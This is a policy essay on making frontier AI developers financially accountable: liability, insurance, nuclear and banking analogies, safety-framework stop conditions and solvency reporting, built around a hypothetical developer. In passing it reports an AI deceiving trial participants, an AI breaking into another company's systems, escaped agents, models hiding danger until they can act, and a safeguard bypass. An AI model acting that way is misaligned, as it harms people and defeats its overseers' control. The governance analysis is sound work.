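*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In its example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. The developer would pay that $2 billion in punitive damages, $20 million to each participant, on top of compensation for the harm they suffered.

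American law is a long way from allowing this. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy the Constitution, and Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never occurred, although Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier and with less information.

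The method also depends on near misses leading to lawsuits. If only one in ten deployments with this risk led to a lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, unless the court multiplied the award by ten. Weil accepts that the approach works badly if small accidents rarely precede large ones. A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's longer law review article, therefore also proposes compulsory insurance for both training and deploying advanced systems. The required cover would grow with a system's dangerous capabilities, and a developer that no insurer would cover could not go ahead.

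Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, develops this into an alternative to private safety auditors. Several American bills would have developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had reason to be lenient because the issuers they rated could go elsewhere. An insurer also wants the developer's business, but it loses money if it underestimates the risk. Under Weil's proposal, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, which takes no expertise in AI. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. These disclosures would show the public how an outsider with money at stake judged the developer, which a prospectus or debt card cannot do.

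### What insurers cover now

Insurers are mostly moving away from AI risks. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Many use standard wording, such as a form described in National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* that removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI.

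An insurer that has filed an exclusion does not have to use it, and many older policies still cover AI losses because they do not mention AI. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the broker Aon estimates that such policies cover more than 90% of insured AI risk. Abraham and Sharkey expect a proper market to follow. Their *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls fears about insurability exaggerated or unwarranted, and notes that cyber insurance began with equally small policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But CSIS notes that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, which is a long wait when AI systems change every few months.

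Frontier developers can get very little insurance cover. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million, and specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the paper that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars' worth, but that cover on that scale "just doesn’t exist on planet Earth".

The limits are low partly because one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers could bear a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Even at $40 million each, 10,000 claims would total $400 billion, over a third of American insurers' surplus.

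Investors could supply some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put cash into a separate company and receive a high yearly payment. If a defined disaster happens, the cash goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand that amount plus another four to six times as much, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Developers could afford far more, so the amount of cover would depend on how many investors would buy the bonds. An AI catastrophe would probably also bring down technology shares, so these investors would lose money just when their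 other holdings were falling.

### How American nuclear operators prove that they can pay

Nuclear operators have to plan for the certain expense of eventually dismantling every reactor and the possible expense of an accident before then.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a formula to set the minimum amount for dismantling a reactor. For the largest reactors, the formula starts with $105 million or $135 million in 1986 dollars, depending on the design. The operator multiplies this by a factor based on how much costs have risen since then, with labour counting for 65%, energy 13% and radioactive waste burial 22%. If labour and energy costs had tripled and burial costs had risen tenfold, the factor would be 4.54, and the $105 million would become $477 million.

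A reactor's operator can pay in advance, build up a fund over the reactor's life, or obtain a guarantee. The money goes into a trust that the operator does not control. Every two years, the operator reports the required amount, the balance, the payments still to come, and its assumptions about costs and investment returns. It reports every year once the reactor is within five years of closing.

These reports have revealed shortfalls. After the 2008 financial crisis, the funds for about a quarter of American reactors fell below the minimum, and in 2009 the NRC asked the owners how they would make up the difference. But the formula for the minimum can underestimate the cost. When the US Government Accountability Office checked twelve reactors in 2012, the formula gave 57% to 76% of the operator's own detailed estimate for five of them. The formula also leaves out the cost of storing spent fuel.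 Vermont Yankee closed in 2014 with a fund that held about half of the estimated total cost of $1.2 billion, so its owner planned to leave the plant standing for decades while the investments grew. A sealed reactor becomes less radioactive over those decades, but stolen or unguarded model weights would not become safer in the same way, so an AI developer's fund would have to be full on the day the company closed.

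The Price-Anderson Act covers nuclear accidents. Each operator buys $500 million of insurance for each site. If the damage exceeds that, all operators share the rest, up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and operators' shares total roughly $16.3 billion. After a $3 billion accident, the insurers would pay the first $500 million, and the operators would pay about $26 million per reactor over two years. Every year, each operator must show that it could pay one year's instalment, for instance with a letter of credit or accounts that show enough cash.

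The insurers also inspect the plants. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to visit regularly and sets each premium partly by what they find. No accident has ever drawn on the operators' shared pool, including the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which cost the insurers about $71 million. The Fukushima accident in Japan has led to more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, several times what the American pool holds. Operators owe nothing beyond the cap, and Congress decides whether victims get the rest.

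Weil opposed this model for AI in 2024 because it caps liability. Weil argued that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. The 2026 proposal uses only the pooling. Every frontier developer would owe a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them caused, which would give each a reason to watch its rivals. But a pool of five is much weaker than a pool of 95. If one of five AI developers fails, the pool loses a fifth of its members, compared with about 1% when one reactor's owner fails. The same accident might also make it hard for the other four developers to raise money.

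### How coal companies guaranteed themselves

Under a 1977 law, American mining companies must guarantee, before they dig, that they will restore the land. Most buy a bond from an insurer, but states could accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay. To qualify, a company could show that it had at least $10 million of tangible net worth, liabilities of no more than 2.5 times its net worth, and short-term assets of at least 1.2 times its short-term debts. An AI developer might report similar measures of solvency.

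Coal prices then fell. Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy, the country's largest coal company, in April 2016. Together they had more than $2 billion of self-bonds. In May 2015 Wyoming had told Alpha that it no longer passed the test and had 90 days to replace $411 million of self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy before the deadline. A company that fails such a test usually can't afford to buy a guarantee from anyone else.

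Wyoming settled for priority claims in bankruptcy of $61 million against Alpha's $411 million in self-bonds and $75 million against Arch's $486 million, or about 15 cents on the dollar. The state did not have to restore the mines, because they were still worth running. The companies kept mining, Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds with outside guarantees when they left bankruptcy, and a successor took over Alpha's Wyoming mines. The self-bonds contributed little to this outcome. A failed AI developer's old models might have no buyer, or only a buyer who wanted them without the safety duties.

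Anthropic and Alphabet would pass almost any self-bonding test today. A captive insurer would in effect be a self-bond, because the developer would own it. The coal cases are a good reason for Trout's ban on captives and for holding at least part of the money outside the developer's control.

### Catastrophes, prices and smaller rivals

No fund could pay for the worst accidents. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about 8,000 times what a $2 billion policy would cover, and accepts that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Weil argues that tighter security, containment and monitoring reduce both moderate accidents and catastrophes, so an insurer that demanded them to protect its $2 billion would make both less likely. This is plausible for a stolen model or an escaped agent. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it can do great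 harm, because an insurer would see few smaller claims from which to learn what to look for.

The government could also cover losses above a certain level, as it does for terrorism, where the scheme is capped at $100 billion a year. CSIS recommends preparing a similar federal backstop for AI. But unless developers paid a fair price for it, taxpayers would take on the risk that the policy was meant to place on developers.

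Critics also doubt that insurers can set premiums without a record of past losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses, and priced cover for reactors that had never melted down. Trout reviewed four kinds of catastrophe insurance and found a more mixed record. Insurers did reasonably well with risks they knew about but could not measure, including nuclear accidents. They did badly with risks they had not imagined, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and long pandemic closures. CSIS thinks the bigger obstacle is that insurers can't see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist. That is an argument for more disclosure, which compulsory insurance would give developers a reason to provide.

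An insurer that based premiums only on revenue or training compute could not reward a careful developer, but it would charge each developer more as its operations grew. However, Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that making companies liable without proof of fault could raise insurance costs so much that the rule would hurt the people it was meant to protect.

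The mandate could also put small developers at a competitive disadvantage. A $200 million premium is trivial for Anthropic, but it is twice the annual revenue that Trout reported for Cohere in 2025. In Texas, the bond requirement drove out small drillers but not large ones. This is partly the rule's purpose, since a company that cannot cover the harm it risks should perhaps not take the risk, but a small developer might be safe and merely short of cash. Trout would apply the mandate only at the frontier and could scale the cover to each developer's activity. Allowing captives would worsen the imbalance, because the largest companies would insure themselves cheaply while their rivals could not find policies to buy.

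### What a developer would report each year

The nuclear reports offer a template. Suppose a law required Northfell to hold $2 billion of accident cover and keep a trust fund for duties that would outlast the company, such as guarding or destroying its model weights. Its yearly statement could look like this.

| Item | Northfell's entry |
|---|---|
| Accident cover required | $2 billion, based on its revenue and its most capable model |
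| Cover in force | $1.6 billion: $1.1 billion from a mutual rated A, $500 million from a catastrophe bond |
| What Northfell pays first | $100 million of any claim |
| Main exclusions | War; models that the insurer has not evaluated |
| Cost of duties that outlast the company | $90 million, for five years of secure storage and staff |
| Held in trust | $60 million, at a bank that Northfell does not control |
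| Shortfall | $400 million of cover, due by 31 March; $30 million in the trust, due by 30 September |
| Change since last year | Cost of cover rose from $120 million to $150 million after the mutual found that nothing checked the agent's commands |

A policy's exclusions need as much attention as its total coverage. Bloomberg Law found that some AI policies cover only a model named in the policy and used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude any "black-box" system the customer cannot explain. That could describe every frontier model, so a $2 billion policy with this exclusion might pay nothing.

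Readers could also use the price of cover to infer how much investors expect to lose. If Northfell paid 12% a year on its catastrophe bond, and investors wanted their expected loss plus four to six times that amount, their expected loss would be about 1.7% to 2.4% of the bond a year. That estimate might be wrong, but it would come from people who would lose money if they set it too low.

A yearly statement would be too slow for a company in trouble. Alpha filed for bankruptcy about ten weeks after Wyoming found that it no longer qualified. Northfell would also have to report within days if its insurer cancelled the policy or refused to cover a new model. The insurer would have to notify the regulator separately, in case Northfell did not.

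## The view that developers should say in advance when they would stop

A trust fund can pay people to guard Northfell's weights after the company closes, but someone still has to decide when it should close. Some people think a developer should decide this in advance and publish a list of stop conditions. Without such a list, managers must decide under pressure, with a loan due or a rival's new model on sale, and outsiders can't tell whether the company has passed its own limit.

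A developer might have to stop because it runs out of money, a model crosses a safety threshold, or a government orders it to. The finance staff may see a cash shortage coming months ahead, and a shortage threatens everything the company does, including protecting its model weights. Researchers are usually the first to know that a model is dangerous, and they may need to halt only one training run while the company keeps serving customers. A government order can come without warning.

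### What the safety frameworks would halt

Most published stop conditions concern safety thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found that nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development.

Anthropic made one of the firmest promises about when it would stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the revision's lead author, concedes that Anthropic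 was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause unilaterally.

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. Suppose Northfell adopted the same rules, had a model that could do all its researchers' work, and had two rivals. If both rivals were far behind, Northfell would have to delay until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. If both had equally capable models and strong safeguards, Northfell would have to delay until its own safeguards were as good. But if one rival had caught up and had weak safeguards, neither promise would apply.

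That last case is probably the most dangerous of the three, and it may be the most likely. Amodei pointed out that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The company remains free to pause in any circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. But it could have paused without writing that down, and a reader can't check whether it has given pausing enough consideration.

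It is also hard for outsiders to tell how near the threshold is. Anthropic's promises apply once its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress in a way that looks likely to accelerate further. METR estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain coming from AI. That estimate doesn't show how near the second condition is, because it covers well-specified tasks, whereas Anthropic's test concerns capabilities overall and compares progress with that made without much help from AI. In July Anthropic also clarified that it would not count a case in which AI had greatly sped up its research but the overall pace was steady or slowing.

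OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement. Development can resume only once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A model would reach that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must then announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

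| Framework | What the developer measures | Who decides | What halts | Effect of competitors' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether AI can replace its researchers or double the pace of progress | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and an oversight trust if the case for going ahead rests largely on rivals' risks | Development and deployment | Determines whether the promise to delay applies |
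| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical capability in three areas | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Further development | May justify weaker safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Internal governance bodies | Deployment or development "may" go on hold | Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its own adherence may depend on other developers |
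| Meta, 2025 | Whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack | A leadership team | Development, if Meta cannot reduce the risk | A rival's equally capable model could mean that Meta's is not unique |

xAI commits itself to less than these four. METR found conditions for halting deployment in its framework but none for halting development, and xAI describes its thresholds as ones it "may" use. One of them is refreshingly exact: a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous questions that xAI wants it to refuse. xAI also wrote in 2025 that it would temporarily shut down a running system if leaving it on would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe.

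### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

OpenAI had to apply its clause in August. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting for more secure computers. Smaller training runs continued, and safety research had priority in moving to the more secure computers.

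This interruption was expensive, but it did not halt all further development. The clause doesn't specify whether "development" means one model or the whole research programme, or whether failing to rule out a capability counts as reaching it. OpenAI settled both questions itself during the event. The threshold may not have triggered the pause. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, they began by 4 August, before the company reached its finding about Astra. The more likely cause is an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

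OpenAI adopted a much better stop condition for its day-to-day work. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule specifies a measurement, a deadline and who must act, and it defaults to a pause when the teams are unsure. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. In September the company also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

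Anthropic paused on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, putting off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

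No published threshold required this delay. The newsletter thezvi had interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, and Mowshowitz had reported that many outsiders did not expect its safety policy to interfere much with business plans. The delay is evidence against both expectations. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% that day, adding roughly $190 billion to its market value. The six-week delay clearly didn't frighten shareholders, but the rise is only weak evidence that they like delays, because rumours of a code-breaking discovery had spread over the weekend and may have contributed.

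Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop". This is the most important stop condition any developer has offered, but it does not specify a measurement, a date or who would judge whether it has been met. Anthropic may supply some of these details soon, since it plans a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

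### The argument for closing a company

A 2026 essay, *A frontier AI company should shut down*, goes further and argues that one leading developer, no matter which, should close now and announce that it does not know how to make its technology safe. Developers often say that stopping alone is pointless because someone else will build the same thing. The essay replies that this ignores how governments would react if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars shut down over a danger it had studied closely. Other developers would also see that at least one competitor was willing to stop, which might make an agreement easier.

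The author expects a closure to work better than racing ahead while doing some safety research, but doesn't expect it to solve the problem by itself. A company that found closure too wasteful could instead spend its whole budget on safety research and coordination until the money ran out. The author asks readers who think a developer should stop one day but not yet under what conditions it should stop, how anyone would know those conditions had been met, and why anyone should believe the company would follow through.

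Readers of the essay raised several good objections. A less scrupulous rival could immediately cite the company's closure as evidence of how powerful AI had become, and invite investors to fund its own, supposedly safer version. The public might conclude that the company had quit because it was losing. The government might demand the weights and chips for national security and give them to another contractor, in which case the closure would mainly remove the most cautious people from the work.

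Publishing the conditions early would answer the suspicion that the company stopped because it was losing. If Northfell named its test while it was ahead and closed two years later after failing it, critics would find it harder to call the decision an excuse. Early publication would do little to answer the objection about an unscrupulous rival, which Anthropic and OpenAI both seem to accept in different ways. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, and promised to help build the systems that a credible pause would need. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

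Another objection is that a company may be unable to stop even if its leaders want to. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for a lack of candour. One reader described this as a failed attempt to stop the company, but the board did not order it to close. After the dismissal, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. A board has little power to stop the work if the staff can continue it at another company.

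Another reader suggested that a company about to list its shares should first secure the option of shutting itself down. Anthropic is fairly well placed to do this, since it is a public benefit corporation and its founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Under Delaware law, dissolving a company generally takes a board resolution and the votes of a majority of the shares, so the founders could probably win the shareholder vote. The managers and the board could halt training without a shareholder vote. Several readers preferred this much smaller step, in which the company would stop building stronger models but keep selling and improving the ones it had.

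### How banks plan for their own end

Financial regulators already require large banks to plan for their own failure. The largest American banks must file resolution plans, often called living wills, with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Each plan describes how the bank could go through bankruptcy quickly without badly damaging the financial system, and the public can read a summary. Large banks below the top tier file a different plan with the FDIC, which would have to take them over if they failed.

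A resolution plan is for a bank that has failed. British regulators also want smaller banks to be able to close before they fail. Since October 2025, banks and building societies that are not systemically important have had to prepare for a solvent exit, in which they stop taking deposits and repay or transfer the ones they hold while they can still pay everyone. Each firm must choose indicators for when it should consider an exit, estimate the cost, identify obstacles and state who would decide. Once an exit becomes a reasonable prospect, the firm must write a detailed plan for it. Similar rules for insurers took effect in June 2026.

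A British investment firm must notify the regulator if its capital falls below a quarter of its yearly fixed costs, or if its liquid assets fall below about one month of those costs. If Northfell's fixed costs were $6 billion a year, including the $4 billion for its computing contract, these triggers would be $1.5 billion of capital and $500 million of liquid assets. Northfell has $7 billion of capital and $1 billion in the bank, so it would pass both tests even though it can't repay the $4 billion loan due in March. A developer that borrows heavily needs a trigger based partly on debts due soon.

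Silicon Valley Bank filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC in December 2022, and regulators had not finished reviewing it when the bank failed three months later. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when the authorities closed the bank. The resolution plan was of little use in such a fast failure. The government guaranteed every deposit, and the FDIC needed more than two weeks to find a buyer.

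Credit Suisse had much longer to act. Its customers withdrew 138 billion Swiss francs of deposits in the last quarter of 2022, yet it met its capital and liquidity requirements. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready when confidence collapsed the following March. They decided not to use it, partly because they feared setting off an international financial crisis. Instead, they arranged a sale to UBS under emergency legislation, with large public guarantees.

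These cases suggest that a plan is most useful when its triggers come early and the people in charge are willing to carry it out. A developer should have more time than Silicon Valley Bank did, because it has no depositors who can demand their money in an afternoon. The closest equivalent to a bank run is a missed lease payment that makes years of rent due at once. The Swiss case is more worrying for safety, because a government that depended on a developer's models might also set aside the developer's plan at the last moment.

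### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The third reason for stopping arose in the United States on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company took both models offline the same day.

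The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to establish each user's nationality. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. The government was worried about a way to get around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, the government did not publish the order, so outsiders could not judge whether the halt was proportionate to the danger.

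The department later allowed some trusted partners to use the models and ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic still made an operating profit in the quarter that included the halt. A developer can therefore withdraw its best models within a day and survive more than two weeks without them, at least if it has older models to sell and plenty of cash.

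If the rule about employees cuts off foreign researchers and engineers from a model, some of the people who monitor it or repair its safeguards may be locked out just when the government thinks it is dangerous. A developer needs a list of staff who could lawfully keep working on each model, and enough of them on every shift. It should also know in advance which older model each customer can fall back on, because a hospital that has built its software around the newest one can't rewrite it quickly.

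### Whether computing contracts make stopping unaffordable

With about $900 billion promised to suppliers, Anthropic might seem unable to stop, whatever its safety framework requires.

Anthropic can clearly afford a short pause. Its computing cost about $750 million a week in the third quarter. Leaving all of it idle for six weeks would have wasted about $4.5 billion, or less than 2% of the company's cash and investments after the share sale. Delaying one training run costs much less, because the machines can serve customers or do safety research in the meantime.

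A permanent end to new training would cost far more, because customers would probably leave for better models. With flat revenue, Anthropic's money would run out around the end of 2030. If revenue fell by a fifth each year from now on, the money would run out early that year. The contracts would eventually bankrupt a company that stopped new training, but Anthropic would have years to renegotiate them.

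Northfell could afford a much shorter pause. It owes $1 billion a quarter under its computing contract and has $1 billion in the bank, so it could not afford even three idle months. Its cash matters more to whether it could pause than the total value of the contract. A developer that wants to be able to stop must hold enough money to keep paying its bills during the pause, and investors may regard that money as wasted.

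Developers could also negotiate a right to suspend deliveries. Suppose Northfell could defer its computing for up to six months after a safety halt by paying a quarter of the normal price. A six-month halt would then cost $500 million instead of $2 billion. Suppliers would charge for this right, and lenders who rely on the developer's payments might refuse to allow it. Anthropic's financing from Broadcom could instead make a halt more expensive, since the interest rate could rise if the halt reduced sales.

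The other way to recover the money is to rent out the computing capacity. Computing is scarce enough that a company stopping alone could probably find customers quickly. But the most likely customers are its rivals, and renting to them would speed up the work it had stopped for safety reasons. If a government halted every developer at once, there would be few customers at any price.

### A table of stop conditions for Northfell

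Northfell's board could combine these lessons in one table. The amounts are invented. Each row names someone who must act and shows how much money would be available when they did.

| Trigger | Measurement | Who decides | Money reserved | First actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash is running out | Cash and expected receipts, minus debts due within six months, fall below the $900 million cost of closing | The board, within five days | $900 million for staff, refunds and moving customers | Start no new training; tell the regulator; seek new funding for 30 days, then begin to close |
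| A new model may be too dangerous | Northfell's tests and an outside evaluator's cannot rule out a listed capability, and the safeguards for it are not working | Helen Brandt, head of preparedness, can stop the run; only the board can restart it | $1 billion for six months of idle computing, if Northfell can resell half | Save and lock the weights; move staff to the safeguards; publish the halt within three days |
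| An agent may be out of control | Staff cannot explain a critical alarm within 30 minutes | The safety lead on duty | None beyond the normal budget | Pause the agent and cut its network access |
| A government orders a halt | The written order arrives | The chief executive, on legal advice | $300 million for refunds | Move customers to an older model; give control to staff who may lawfully keep access |
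| Northfell cannot make its models safe | Two successive models fail the same safety test after a year of repairs | The board and independent trustees | $90 million in trust for guarding or destroying the weights | End all training; decide which models can stay on sale; start to close if none can |

The first row would apply to Northfell immediately. It has $1 billion in cash and expects another $1 billion from customers, but it must repay $4 billion in March, so the measurement is minus $2 billion. The board would have 30 days to extend the loan or borrow against the data centres.

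Northfell also can't fund all the reserves in the table, which total $2.29 billion, more than twice its cash. It could count the same money towards several rows, but one event may lead to another. A government order, for example, could cut sales and bring on the cash shortage. Northfell would have to raise more money, borrow less, or disclose in its report that its reserves are too small to carry out some of these promises.

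The last row is the most debatable. A board could choose an easy test or describe a second failure as a different problem, so the trustees need a vote and the outside evaluator needs to see the results. A year of repairs may also be too long if the first failure is alarming enough. Still, unlike a bare statement that "we would stop", the row gives employees and the public something definite to hold the company to.

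Northfell should also practise stopping. Once a year, it could switch off its newest model for a few willing customers, time how long they take to move to the older one, and check that the people named in the table can lock the weights. Its report could then give the date of the last drill and what went wrong.

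## The view that mandatory solvency reports would do little good or cause harm

If Northfell published its stop conditions with current figures, its customers and lenders would learn that it is $2 billion short of what it must repay in March. The bank might refuse to extend the loan, customers might move to a rival's model, and engineers paid partly in shares might look for other jobs. Northfell could then fail even if it had been a week away from a deal with the bank. Sceptics of compulsory reports fear this kind of damage, and they also doubt that the reports would contain much useful information.

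### Whether a warning brings on the failure

Auditors already give warnings of this kind in going-concern opinions, which they issue when they have substantial doubt that a company will last another year. Anna Pinedo, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, has said that a company in this position may face stricter loan terms or a credit downgrade, and that competitors may gain if its relations with customers suffer.

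Many companies survive an auditor's warning, at least for a time. Among distressed British companies audited between 1986 and 1993, three out of four warnings were not followed by failure before the next accounts. When a company does fail, it is hard to tell whether the warning caused it, because auditors warn about weak companies, which often fail anyway. Suppose 25 of every 100 companies with a warning fail, and 22 would have failed without one. Researchers would see the 25 failures but could not observe that the warnings caused three of them.

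Attempts to separate the two causes have had mixed results. In the British sample, companies with a warning were no more likely to fail than those without one. Some later American research finds that warnings hasten bankruptcies. One analysis found that the effect grew after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s but not during the 2008 financial crisis. The effect is probably real, but it seems small compared with that of the distress that prompted the warning.

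One reason may be that investors often see the trouble coming. *Does the market know?* found that in the 30 days before a company received a warning, its shares did about 10% worse than those of similarly distressed companies. Short sellers, who profit when a price falls, also increased their bets. OpenAI has no public share price and publishes no accounts, so a warning about it would be more of a surprise and could do more damage.

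Required reports can also calm a market. Krishnan, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Management Going Concern Reporting by Firms Whose Auditors Are Not Concerned*, studied the going-concern assessments that American managers must now make themselves, and found that these gave investors some clarity. Anthropic published its $900.9 billion of commitments on 10 November and still sold its shares above the advertised range. Anthropic had plenty of cash, so this is weak evidence about a company in trouble, but it suggests that lenders and investors can read a very large number without panicking. Regular figures would probably frighten them less than a single sudden warning, because they would see the position worsen gradually.

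### What happened when regulators published bank stress tests

In a stress test, regulators estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would still have enough capital. American regulators published results for the 19 largest banking groups in May 2009, during the financial crisis. Ten of the groups needed more capital, about $75 billion in all. Nine raised enough within six months, and the tenth, the car lender GMAC, got more money from the Treasury. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that investors had mostly guessed which banks would need more capital, but not how much they would need.

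This is good evidence that publishing bad news about solvency need not cause a collapse. But the Treasury had promised capital to any of the banks that could not raise it privately, which probably reassured investors as much as the figures did, and nobody has made a similar promise to Northfell's creditors.

European regulators had less success. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks and failed seven, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the July 2011 test and needed a rescue by October. A solvency report based on mild assumptions could mislead people in the same way. If developers chose their own scenarios, Northfell could assume that its revenue would double every year and report no problem.

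Another drawback is that banks may run their business to look good in the test, as the economists Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra have pointed out. Northfell could borrow $3 billion on 30 December and repay it on 2 January, so that its year-end report showed $4 billion in the bank instead of $1 billion. A rule could prevent this fairly easily by requiring the lowest cash balance of each month.

### Standard warnings nobody reads

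A close reading of Anthropic's prospectus in the newsletter thezvi described such documents as mostly repetitive boilerplate that no one will read, though with some parts that matter. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) made the same point with parody risk factors, in which an AI company offers no guarantee that its products won't cause the collapse of civilisation and admits that it doesn't know how they work.

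A company's lawyers have good reason to warn about everything, because a broad warning helps defend the company in court and takes almost no effort to repeat. But if every developer prints the same warning every year, investors can't use it to tell which developers are careful or which years were bad.

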